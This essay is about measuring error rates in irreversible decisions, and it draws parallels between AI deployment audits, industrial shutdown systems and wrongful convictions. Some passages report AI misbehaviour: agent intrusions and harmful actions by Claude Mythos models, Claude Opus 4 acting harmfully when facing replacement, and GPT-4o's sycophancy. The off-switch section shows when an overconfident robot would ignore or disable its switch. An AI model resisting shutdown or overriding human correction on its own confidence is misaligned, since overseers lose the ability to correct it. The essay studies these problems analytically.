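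Outsiders sometimes catch incidents that developers miss or don't disclose. The Next Web also mentions researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. If outsiders kept their own lists of incidents, capture–recapture could in principle estimate how many both they and the developers had missed, but only among actions visible from outside.

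### An audit of a million runs

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs avoids many of these biases. Suppose a developer has complete logs of 1,000,000 agent runs. A monitor flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers read all 2,000 and find real errors in 200. The reviewers then read 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find errors in two.

| | Runs | Read by reviewers | Errors found | Estimated errors |
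|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 399 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 202 | 599 |

The estimate for the unflagged runs applies the error rate in the sample to all of them:

998,000 × 2 / 5,000 ≈ 400 missed errors

So the monitor caught about a third of the errors, and the error rate is about 0.06%, three times the detected rate of 0.02%. Because the sample contained only two errors, the 95% interval for the number of missed errors is wide, from roughly 50 to 1,440. The monitor may therefore have caught anywhere from 12% to 80% of the errors.

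Without the random sample, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 99.8%. Reading 5,000 more runs, chosen at random, narrows the range to between about 0.025% and 0.16%. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the upper bound from the rule of three would have been about 600 missed errors, three times as many as the monitor caught.

These numbers can show whether the deployment was wrong. If the developer had claimed that fewer than one run in 5,000 would contain an error, or fewer than 200 in a million runs, the claim would be inconsistent with the audit. If it had claimed fewer than one in 1,000, we couldn't tell from the audit whether it was right, because the total could be above or below 1,000. A larger sample would probably be enough to tell. If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged runs and found 20 errors, the estimate would still be about 400 missed errors, but the interval would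 shrink to between 240 and 620. Adding the 200 flagged errors would put the total between 440 and 820, which is below 1,000.

The result depends on the reviewers' accuracy, especially when errors are rare. If they recognise only half of the errors in the unflagged runs, the estimate of missed errors should double to 800. If they wrongly mark one sound run in 5,000 as an error, false alarms would account for one of the two apparent errors in the sample on average, so the true number missed might be nearer 200. Getting a second opinion on each apparent error takes little work because there are so few, but finding the errors that reviewers overlook means rereading a great many runs.

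The interval applies only to these million runs. It remains valid even if one flaw caused many of the errors, because the reviewers chose the sample at random. It doesn't cover next month's runs, since a new flaw or kind of task could change the error rate.

Random samples are also nearly useless for finding errors as rare as Claude's intrusions. Suppose ten such runs were hidden among the 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's initial scan did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about 122 million randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one. For such errors, a developer has to rely on targeted searches, and it can measure how likely those searches are to detect an incident only for the kinds of incident it already knows about or can imitate.

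### Do methods from courts and hospitals carry over?

Courts decide thousands of fairly similar cases each year, while AI developers make only a few releases, each different from the last. In Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Using the older model's rate to estimate its successor's would have given a figure more than twice the actual one. Combining releases from different companies would be even harder to justify.

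This is a good reason not to quote a general error rate for AI releases, but it doesn't prevent judging a single release by its own runs, which can number in the millions within days. Virginia's laboratories had to wait decades for a test that could check old convictions, whereas a developer with good logs could audit a release in its first week. However, the audit can show that the decision was wrong only after the developer has made it.

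Misuse is a second difficulty because attackers adapt, whereas the blood and semen in an old case file don't change in response to a new DNA test. Next month's attacks may be unlike anything in this month's sample, which undermines forecasts of rare behaviour and any projection that relies on a stable pattern of discovery. But an audit of March's runs still gives a valid estimate for March.

An attack invented after release can also expose an error in the decision to deploy. If the developer justified deployment by saying that the system's filters would resist determined attackers, and the new attack would have worked on the day of release, then that justification was false from the start. The time attackers need to find such an attack is part of the detection lag, so a low count of successful attacks in the first weeks is weak evidence that the filters are robust.

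The objection about shared flaws is more serious. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. Millions of conversations with one model are therefore less independent than millions of separate decisions. Criminal justice has shared flaws too, since a court system can rely on the same faulty forensic method in thousands of cases, but juries and witnesses vary from one trial to the next.

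A random sample can be used to estimate how often errors occur, whatever their cause, so it accounts for a shared flaw that is already causing errors but can't reveal one that nothing has yet triggered. Until a misconfigured test gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, reviewers could have read any number of its transcripts without learning what it would do with that access. A low error rate per run is also poor reassurance if all the copies might fail on the same day, because an average across runs doesn't measure the risk of many failing together.

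The random audit with bounds is therefore the most defensible method for hosted models with complete logs, provided errors are not extremely rare. Survival curves could show how long flaws take to surface if developers recorded when each one began and when it was found, though the number of systems will stay small. Chain-ladder projections are unreliable while discoveries come in bursts after a scandal. Comparing companies by their detected error rates is valid only if they search equally hard, and there is no sign that they do.

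Auditors can't draw a random sample of how people use open-weight models, because the copies run on thousands of computers whose owners have no duty to keep logs or share them. Researchers can still test the published weights, which outsiders usually can't do with a hosted model, and a single test can prove that a stated reason for releasing the model was false. But tests can't measure how often people misuse the copies, and the incidents that come to light give only a minimum count.

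## How could error rates be estimated for decisions to shut down or withhold an AI system?

Once a developer shuts down an AI system, nobody can observe what it would have done next, so it is hard to tell whether the shutdown was necessary. If the system keeps running, the developer can audit it using the logs it produces.

An unnecessary stop is a decision to shut down or withhold a system that would have been acceptable. A missed stop is a decision to leave a system running when it should have been shut down. Retiring a model because it costs too much to run is not an error, even if the model would have behaved well.

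When an AI system that should have been stopped stays in use, the mistake can come to light through harm, complaints or an audit. An unnecessary stop is rarely discovered, because no one can observe what the system would have done if it had been in use. This problem, known as selective labels, also hides mistaken withdrawals of life support.

### Emergency shutdowns in industry

Chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic systems that close a valve or cut the power when, for example, the pressure gets too high. These systems can also make two kinds of error. An unnecessary trip stops the plant when there is no danger. A hidden failure leaves the shutdown system broken but unnoticed, so it won't work in an emergency. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a university text, uses the spurious trip rate to measure the first and the probability of failure on demand to measure the second.

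Unnecessary trips are easy to count, because production stops and the instruments show that nothing was wrong. To find hidden failures, operators have to test the system regularly. If such failures occur at a constant rate and every test reveals them, the chance that the system is broken rises steadily from zero just after a test to rate × interval just before the next. The average is half of that:

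average probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval / 2

For a system that develops 0.02 hidden failures a year and is tested yearly, this gives 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, so the system would fail in about one emergency in 100. Testing it every six months would halve that rate. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the average share of time the system is out of action, which here is between three and four days a year.

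*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, restricts the formula to systems that are needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. It also assumes quick repairs.

A bigger problem is that tests miss some failures. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it overly optimistic in many applications to assume otherwise, because creating a realistic emergency is often impractical or even dangerous. Suppose yearly tests reveal 90% of hidden failures and the rest persist until the equipment is replaced after ten years:

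0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019

The 10% of failures that the tests miss contribute more to the risk than the other 90% combined. Some faults aren't caused by wear. For example, a gas detector installed in the wrong corner can pass every test and still miss a leak. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, has a separate category for such "test independent failures".

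Engineers can trade one kind of error for the other by adding a second sensor. In this invented example, each sensor causes 0.1 unnecessary trips and develops 0.02 hidden failures a year, and a yearly test finds every hidden failure. The sensors fail independently.

| What it takes to stop the plant | Unnecessary trips a year | Chance of failing in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from the only sensor | 0.1 | 1% |
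| A signal from either of two sensors | 0.2 | 0.013% |
| Signals from both sensors | Almost none | 2% |

An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether one safety team can block a release or two must agree. Adding a second sensor or safety team helps less when both tend to miss the same problems. If one in ten hidden failures disabled both sensors at once, the 0.013% would rise to about 0.11%.

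### What carries over to AI

The formula suits the mechanical parts of an AI shutdown because they can break unnoticed and staff can test them. Staff can check, for example, whether they can cut off an agent's access or whether a monitor's alerts reach anyone. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months on some contractors' exchanges. A monthly test of those exchanges would have found the gap within about a month.

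The formula doesn't suit the judgement that a system is dangerous. A manufacturer can measure how often a valve sticks by observing many identical valves, but no safety team has judged hundreds of similar AI models. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A developer also has no equivalent of the pressure gauge. If it stops a model because of what the model might do next month, no instrument will show afterwards whether the danger was real. Unnecessary stops, which plant operators notice immediately, are therefore the errors that AI developers are least likely to discover.

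### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse, such as the mass production of deceptive text. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the stages allowed time to analyse risks and benefits between releases.

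In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That observation came from the smaller versions of GPT-2, and misuse was hard to spot. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If it correctly identified human writing at the same rate, and one text in 1,000 came from GPT-2, only about 2% of the texts it flagged would be GPT-2's.

There is better evidence that the last few months of withholding prevented little. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten, the May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the improvement was therefore public by August. By then, more than five groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had published a full-size model. But misuse depends on more than credibility. Researchers at the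 Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and the ratings don't show how much the full model would have helped them.

People could not observe how the public would use the full model until its release in November. Even if nobody had misused it afterwards, a February release might still have been unsafe, because the public would not have had nine months' warning or OpenAI's published detector.

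Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Evidence about misuse can't refute Clark's argument, but a developer could use it to defend almost any delay.

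### The removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. Users noticed the problem quickly because those who had used GPT-4o could compare it with its replacement.

If OpenAI assumed that GPT-5 would satisfy everyone who relied on GPT-4o, the protests showed that it was wrong. But they are not evidence that GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it, since some may have missed its flattery, the flaw that had led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April. The complaints also can't be used to estimate what share of users were worse off, because they came from the users who cared most. Comparing how similar users fared with each model over several months would give stronger evidence.

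The restoration doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that OpenAI changed its mind, perhaps only to keep its subscribers.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough.

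Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic's training delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and moved on to later stages of their training. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Outside evaluators whom Anthropic has given "employee-like access" may also be able to check.

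The published figures for the effect of these measures are forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this practice, if continued, to delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two similar forecasts only weakly support each other, because they are for different milestones and both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

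Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not reflect investors' reaction to the news. Even if it did, investors' reactions can't show whether the delay was needed.

The training delay would be an unnecessary stop if Anthropic's existing security and alignment methods were already adequate. Security specialists could test the security by attacking a copy of the November defences. A successful attack would support the delay, and a failed one would be some evidence against it, though a government's hackers might have succeeded. Alignment is harder to check because it would require training one model with the November methods and another with the improved ones. Good behaviour by the delayed model alone wouldn't show whether the extra work had been necessary.

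The pause on releases is easier to assess. Anthropic can run the old classifiers on attacks that people invent later and measure how many get through. Because the models already exist, Anthropic can also test how much help they would have given an attacker. OpenAI could do the same with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout it halted in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

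### Keeping the weights

A developer can reverse a shutdown if it has kept the model's weights. If the developer deletes every copy, nobody can restart the model or test it again.

*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep the records. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

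Anthropic gave several reasons for the pledge. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. Some Claude models have also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means but took harmful actions when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes models will be less inclined to resist if retirement doesn't mean deletion. More speculatively, it thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

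Researchers can identify some unnecessary stops by testing the systems later, if their weights were preserved. Suppose a developer shuts down an agent because it believes the agent breaks a restriction in more than 10 of every 10,000 runs. Years later, researchers restart the agent on 10,000 tasks drawn at random from the original logs and find three violations. The 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8 violations per 10,000 runs, entirely below 10. If the recreated tasks are realistic and the researchers missed no violations, the shutdown was an error.

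Anthropic's pledge doesn't cover models that the company abandons before release or significant internal use. Such a test would be useful for these models too, since decisions to withhold them are especially hard to check. Keeping the weights also doesn't give outsiders access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the pledge but says the main task left is finding practical ways to keep old models accessible.

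Later testing can't fully show what would have happened if the system had kept running. The weights are only part of a deployed system, which also includes its instructions, filters, tools and stored memory. Even if the developer keeps all of these, the websites and people the system dealt with will have changed. Researchers can rerun the model many times from the point where it was stopped to see what it might have done, but they can't tell what it would have done that day. Users also can't get back the help they went without, so even a reversible shutdown causes some permanent loss.

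### The off-switch game

A shutdown can also fail because the system prevents it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would benefit from leaving its off switch working. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what she values. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she never makes a mistake, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the action only when it would do harm.

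If the human sometimes errs, the robot has to weigh her mistakes against its own. In the hypothetical cases below, switching off is worth zero, and the human is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

| Chance that the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she errs 10% of the time | Deferring beats acting if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
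| 60% | +10 | −10 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 95% | +10 | −10 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 95% | +10 | −100 | 4.5 | 8.05 | 34% |

In the first row, for example, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good does better to ignore a human who errs 10% of the time, unless a bad action would be very harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They accept that a robot shouldn't always defer, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

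A system that reasoned this way would need to know how often people are wrong to shut systems down. Existing records can't provide that rate because unnecessary shutdowns are rarely discovered.

The main objection is that the system's confidence may be mistaken. Suppose it believes its action has a 95% chance of being good, as in the second row, but the true chance is 60%, as in the first. It expects to gain half a point by ignoring the human but actually loses three. A confident system therefore stops deferring even when it is wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

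*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game and finds that the human has no incentive to send the robot a false message, but an honest human can still be mistaken. The original result also applies only to a robot whose sole aim is to serve the human, and Claude Opus 4's behaviour in Anthropic's tests is a reason to doubt that trained models meet that condition.

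## How can irreversible decisions be arranged so that their errors can be measured?

Virginia could retest its old convictions only because one serologist kept her swabs while the state destroyed almost everything else. A court system, hospital or AI developer that wants to know its error rate can't count on such luck, so it has to decide before anyone suspects a mistake what evidence to keep and which cases to re-examine.

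### Keeping the evidence by rule

The Justice for All Act of 2004 requires the US government to keep biological evidence from a federal crime while the defendant is in prison for it. Officials may destroy it sooner if they notify the defendant and he doesn't ask for a DNA test within 180 days. This helps prisoners who protest their innocence, but the surviving evidence will come mostly from people who asked for tests or served long sentences. To measure errors, a state would have to keep evidence from a random share of cases, whatever the defendant does. Storage costs money, but a cutting from a stained cloth takes up little room.

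Reviewers need police notes, witness statements and records of line-ups as well as biological samples, because only one-sixth of death-row exonerations involved DNA, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocent Death-Sentenced Prisoners Wait Longer Than Ever for Exoneration* (2024). Prosecutors control much of this material. In Kerry Max Cook's case, they hid a deal with a jailhouse informant and oversaw the destruction of a hair that the defence wanted to test. A Texas court declared Cook innocent in 2024. Of the 19 death-row exonerations that took 30 years or more, 18 involved official misconduct, which is a good reason to have somebody other than the prosecutor hold a copy of the file.

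An AI developer would need to keep complete logs as well as the model's weights. Storing them again costs money, but a more serious problem is that the logs contain users' private conversations.

### Random review by an outside panel

The National Institute of Justice reports a proposal from a summit held by the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Officials would assign cases at random to an outside panel of police, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who would assess the strength of the evidence. Because the assignment is random, researchers could compare the panel's cases with the rest. If prosecutors dropped 6% of the panel's cases and 4% of the others, the extra scrutiny would account for the difference, apart from chance variation. The comparison wouldn't show that the defendants in the additional dropped cases were innocent.

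The Institute also suggests scoring a random sample of cases with a tool based on known warning signs. In a study it funded, researchers at American University compared wrongful convictions with cases in which innocent defendants escaped conviction. A weak prosecution case was one factor associated with wrongful conviction. But such a tool measures the risk of error, and an innocent man convicted on strong but false evidence would be scored as low risk.

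Random review could also cover people who have been executed. Saeed (2026) notes in *What to Know* that Britain quashed the convictions of Derek Bentley and Mahmood Mattan after hanging them, and that China cleared Nie Shubin years after his execution, once investigators had identified the real killer. A random review wouldn't depend on another suspect turning up.

### Recording doubts and hiding the first decision

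People tend to remember having been surer than they were, so their doubts are most useful if they write them down at the time. Eyewitnesses are a well-studied example. The National Institute of Justice cites research showing that a witness's confidence at the first identification is the best guide to accuracy, and that repeated line-ups can contaminate the memory.

Doctors could record the chance that each diagnosis is wrong. If they estimate 2% for each of 500 patients, they should expect about ten wrong diagnoses. If autopsies then revealed 30, the doctors were overconfident. Recording an estimate takes seconds, but a doctor who fears a lawsuit may understate the chance of error.

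Reviewers who know the original decision may defer to it. Police face a similar problem when the officer running a line-up knows who the suspect is and unintentionally gives the witness cues. The Institute's 1999 guidance did not recommend "blind" line-ups, because police departments might struggle to find a detective who didn't know who the suspect was.

A later field test in four American cities, which used blind line-ups throughout, also shows how to build a measurement of error into a decision. Typically five of the six people in a line-up are fillers, whom the police know to be innocent of the crime, so a witness who picks one has made a mistake. Witnesses who saw all the photographs together picked a filler 18% of the time, compared with 12% for those who saw them one by one. With five fillers, that is an average of 3.6% and 2.4% per filler. An innocent suspect who resembles the culprit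 no more than the fillers do would run at least roughly that risk of being picked, and probably a higher one, because the real culprit would be absent from the line-up. Witnesses chose the suspect about equally often under both methods (26% and 27%), but nobody knew how many of those choices were right.

A panel reviewing old trials could work from files with the verdict removed. This takes time, and it fails for famous cases because the panel would already know the verdict. If the files included acquittals, the panel could also look for false acquittals. Laudan (2015), in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, counted more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions but virtually no well-designed study of false acquittals.

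### How many cases to check

The size of a random audit depends on the expected error rate, p, and the margin of error that the auditors will accept. For 95% confidence:

cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

If the rate is about 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,500 cases.

| Expected error rate | Margin (percentage points) | Cases needed |
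|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 15,400 |

The required sample size is nearly the same whether there are 100,000 decisions or ten million, but halving the margin of error quadruples it. Tracking improvement also takes large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, auditors would need about 4,700 cases from before the change and as many from after it.

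If a panel spent 40 hours on each of 1,500 trials, the audit would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 person-years of full-time work. That workload would be large for a single county but manageable for a whole country.

Lost files add more uncertainty to the estimated error rate than a small sample does. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 files are missing and reviewers find 14 errors in the other 1,350. The error rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the missing files has an error, to 10.9%, if all of them do. Drawing more cases wouldn't narrow this range if a tenth of their files were also missing.

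### When the reviewers are wrong

Even a good check can badly distort the estimated error rate when errors are rare. Suppose 15 of 1,500 decisions are wrong, and reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong decisions but also mark 2% of the right ones as wrong.

| | Decisions | Reviewers call them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Right | 1,485 | 30 |
| Total | 1,500 | 42 |

The apparent error rate is 2.8%, almost three times the true rate, and most of the reported errors are false alarms. If 20% of the decisions had been wrong, the same reviewers would have reported 17.6%, which is proportionally much closer to the true rate.

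Auditors who know how accurate the reviewers are can correct the result:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors recognised − false-alarm rate)

The estimated error rate here is (2.8% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 1%. If the auditors wrongly believed that the false-alarm rate was 1%, they would estimate an error rate of 2.3%. They could measure the false-alarm rate by mixing in decisions known to be right, as police do with fillers in a lineup, but estimating a 2% rate to within half a point would take about 3,000 such decisions, twice as many as the audit itself.

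Getting a second opinion takes less work. If another panel with the same accuracy reviewed only the 42 suspected errors, it would confirm about ten, and nearly all of those would be real errors. This works only if the two panels don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### Acting in stages

Some decisions can start with a step that is easy to reverse. A developer can offer a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. If reviewers find no instance of a flaw in 30,000 conversations, then by the rule of three the flaw is unlikely to occur in more than one conversation in 10,000.

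In a staged release, later users have to wait for the benefits, and the earliest users bear more of the risk. A trial also reveals only what somebody measures. For example, OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before launch, and they liked it.

### What a delay would reveal

A death sentence is in effect a two-stage decision, because a court can still reverse it during the years before the execution. Gross and colleagues estimated that prisoners who stay under threat of execution have a cumulative chance of exoneration of 3.8% after 18.9 years and 4.1% after 21.4 years. If 4.1% represents all the errors that would ever be detected, 93% of them surface within 18.9 years.

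The table's figures for shorter waits are calculated as if errors surfaced at a steady pace over the 21.4 years. This approximation would give 88% instead of 93% at 18.9 years.

| Wait before execution | Share of detectable errors that have surfaced | Detectable errors still hidden, per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | About 23% | 31 |
| 10 years | About 47% | 22 |
| 15 years | About 70% | 12 |
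| 18.9 years | 93% | 3 |

Extending the wait from ten years to 15 would reveal about ten more errors per 1,000 sentences. If everyone stayed on death row, the extension would also add nearly 5,000 prisoner-years, or about 500 for each error found. The Death Penalty Information Center describes a heavy toll on taxpayers, victims' families and prisoners. Many families wait for an execution that never happens, since fewer than one in five people sent to death row has been executed, according to The Marshall Project (2026).

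Time alone doesn't reveal mistakes, however. The curve describes prisoners whose lawyers keep working on their cases. In John Huffington's case, the prosecutor withheld two federal reports for over a decade, saying he had decided to wait and see whether the defence filed anything. Some errors also take longer to surface than any wait in the table. By June 2021, 33 people sentenced to death since the 1970s had waited at least 20 years to be exonerated.

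### The option value of delay

In a 1974 paper on the development of wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty can justify postponing an irreversible action even if acting now seems better than never acting. Waiting keeps both choices open until more information arrives, and the benefit of being able to use that information is called option value.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's weights are safe to publish. If they are safe, publication brings a benefit of 10 in each of the next two years. If they are not, publication causes harm of 60, regardless of when they are published. A year of testing would show whether the weights are safe.

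| Choice | If safe (80%) | If unsafe (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting sacrifices an expected benefit of 8 in the first year but avoids an expected harm of 12, so it is better by 4.

That result depends on how quickly errors surface. If testing exposed only a share s of unsafe models within the year, and the developer published whenever it found no problem, waiting would be worth 8 − 12 × (1 − s). That exceeds 4 only if s is more than two-thirds. Among the AI medical devices recalled within five years, about two-fifths were first recalled in year one. If a model's flaws surfaced at that pace, waiting would be worth only 0.8, and publishing now would be better. So a delay needs to be long enough, and the testing good enough, to expose most of the errors that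 matter.

### How sure is sure enough?

An error rate can't show whether to act until somebody judges how bad each kind of error is. A court that wants to minimise expected harm should convict when the probability of guilt, P, satisfies:

P > 1 / (1 + harm of a wrongful acquittal / harm of a wrongful conviction)

The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or a 91% probability of guilt. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports surveys of more than 12,000 people, most of whom rated the two errors as equally bad, which would put the threshold at 50%. A developer who thought releasing an unsafe system was 50 times as bad as withholding a safe one would need to be 98% sure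 a system was safe before releasing it.

The number of guilty people who go free for each innocent person convicted depends on how many innocent people are charged, not only on the threshold. In the invented trials used earlier to define error rates, courts acquitted 900 guilty people and convicted 400 innocent ones, a ratio of 2.25 to one. If the police had charged half as many innocent people, the ratio would have been 4.5 to one with no change in how courts weighed the evidence.

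Blackstone's principle became prominent partly because death was then the only penalty for many crimes, according to *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), which finds no compelling justification for the principle today. This historical objection to the principle is weaker where the punishment is still death.

The philosopher Larry Laudan and the law professor Ronald Allen object that wrongful omissions also have victims, the people whom a wrongly freed offender goes on to harm. In *Deadly Dilemmas II* (2010), they argue that sensible policy has to count the effect of court decisions on later crime.

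In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Laudan (2018) assumed that a wrongly acquitted serial offender commits 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. He set the harm of a wrongful conviction at 2.2, counting 1 for the innocent prisoner and 1.2 for the real culprit's crimes. The threshold for convicting serial offenders is then 1 / (1 + 1.2/2.2), or 65%. For first-time offenders, who he assumed would commit 0.4 crimes, it is 85%.

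The objection is sound, but the 65% threshold depends heavily on Laudan's assumptions. He counts years of wrongful imprisonment as equal to one crime. Counting them as equal to ten crimes would raise the threshold to 90%. But when a court acquits an innocent defendant, the real culprit is usually still free, so most of the culprit's later crimes may not belong in the comparison. Leaving them all out of Laudan's original calculation lowers the threshold to 45%, and courts would then convict some serial offenders who were probably innocent of the crime charged.

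Laudan has also estimated that false acquittals do 4.7 times as much total harm as false convictions, according to a review of his book *The Law's Flaws*. That figure can't set the threshold either, because it depends on how many errors of each kind there are, while the threshold depends on how much harm a single error of each kind does.

### Why an average doesn't settle a single case

An average error rate is useful for judging a policy that treats every case alike. If a wrongful action is ten times as bad as a wrongful omission, the highest acceptable risk of error is about 9%. An audit of 100 random cases that found one error would be large enough to show that the policy meets this limit, because the upper end of the 95% interval is about 5.4%.

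But a low average can hide a group of very doubtful cases. Suppose a state has 1,000 prisoners awaiting execution and 4% are innocent.

| Evidence | Prisoners | Chance that each is innocent | Innocent prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Weak | 100 | 31% | 31 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

The 4% average is well below 9%, but the risk of executing an innocent person is far above the acceptable level for any of the 100 prisoners with weak evidence against them. Sparing all 100 would save 31 of the 40 innocent people but also spare 69 guilty ones. A governor who knew only the average could not tell which warrants to refuse.
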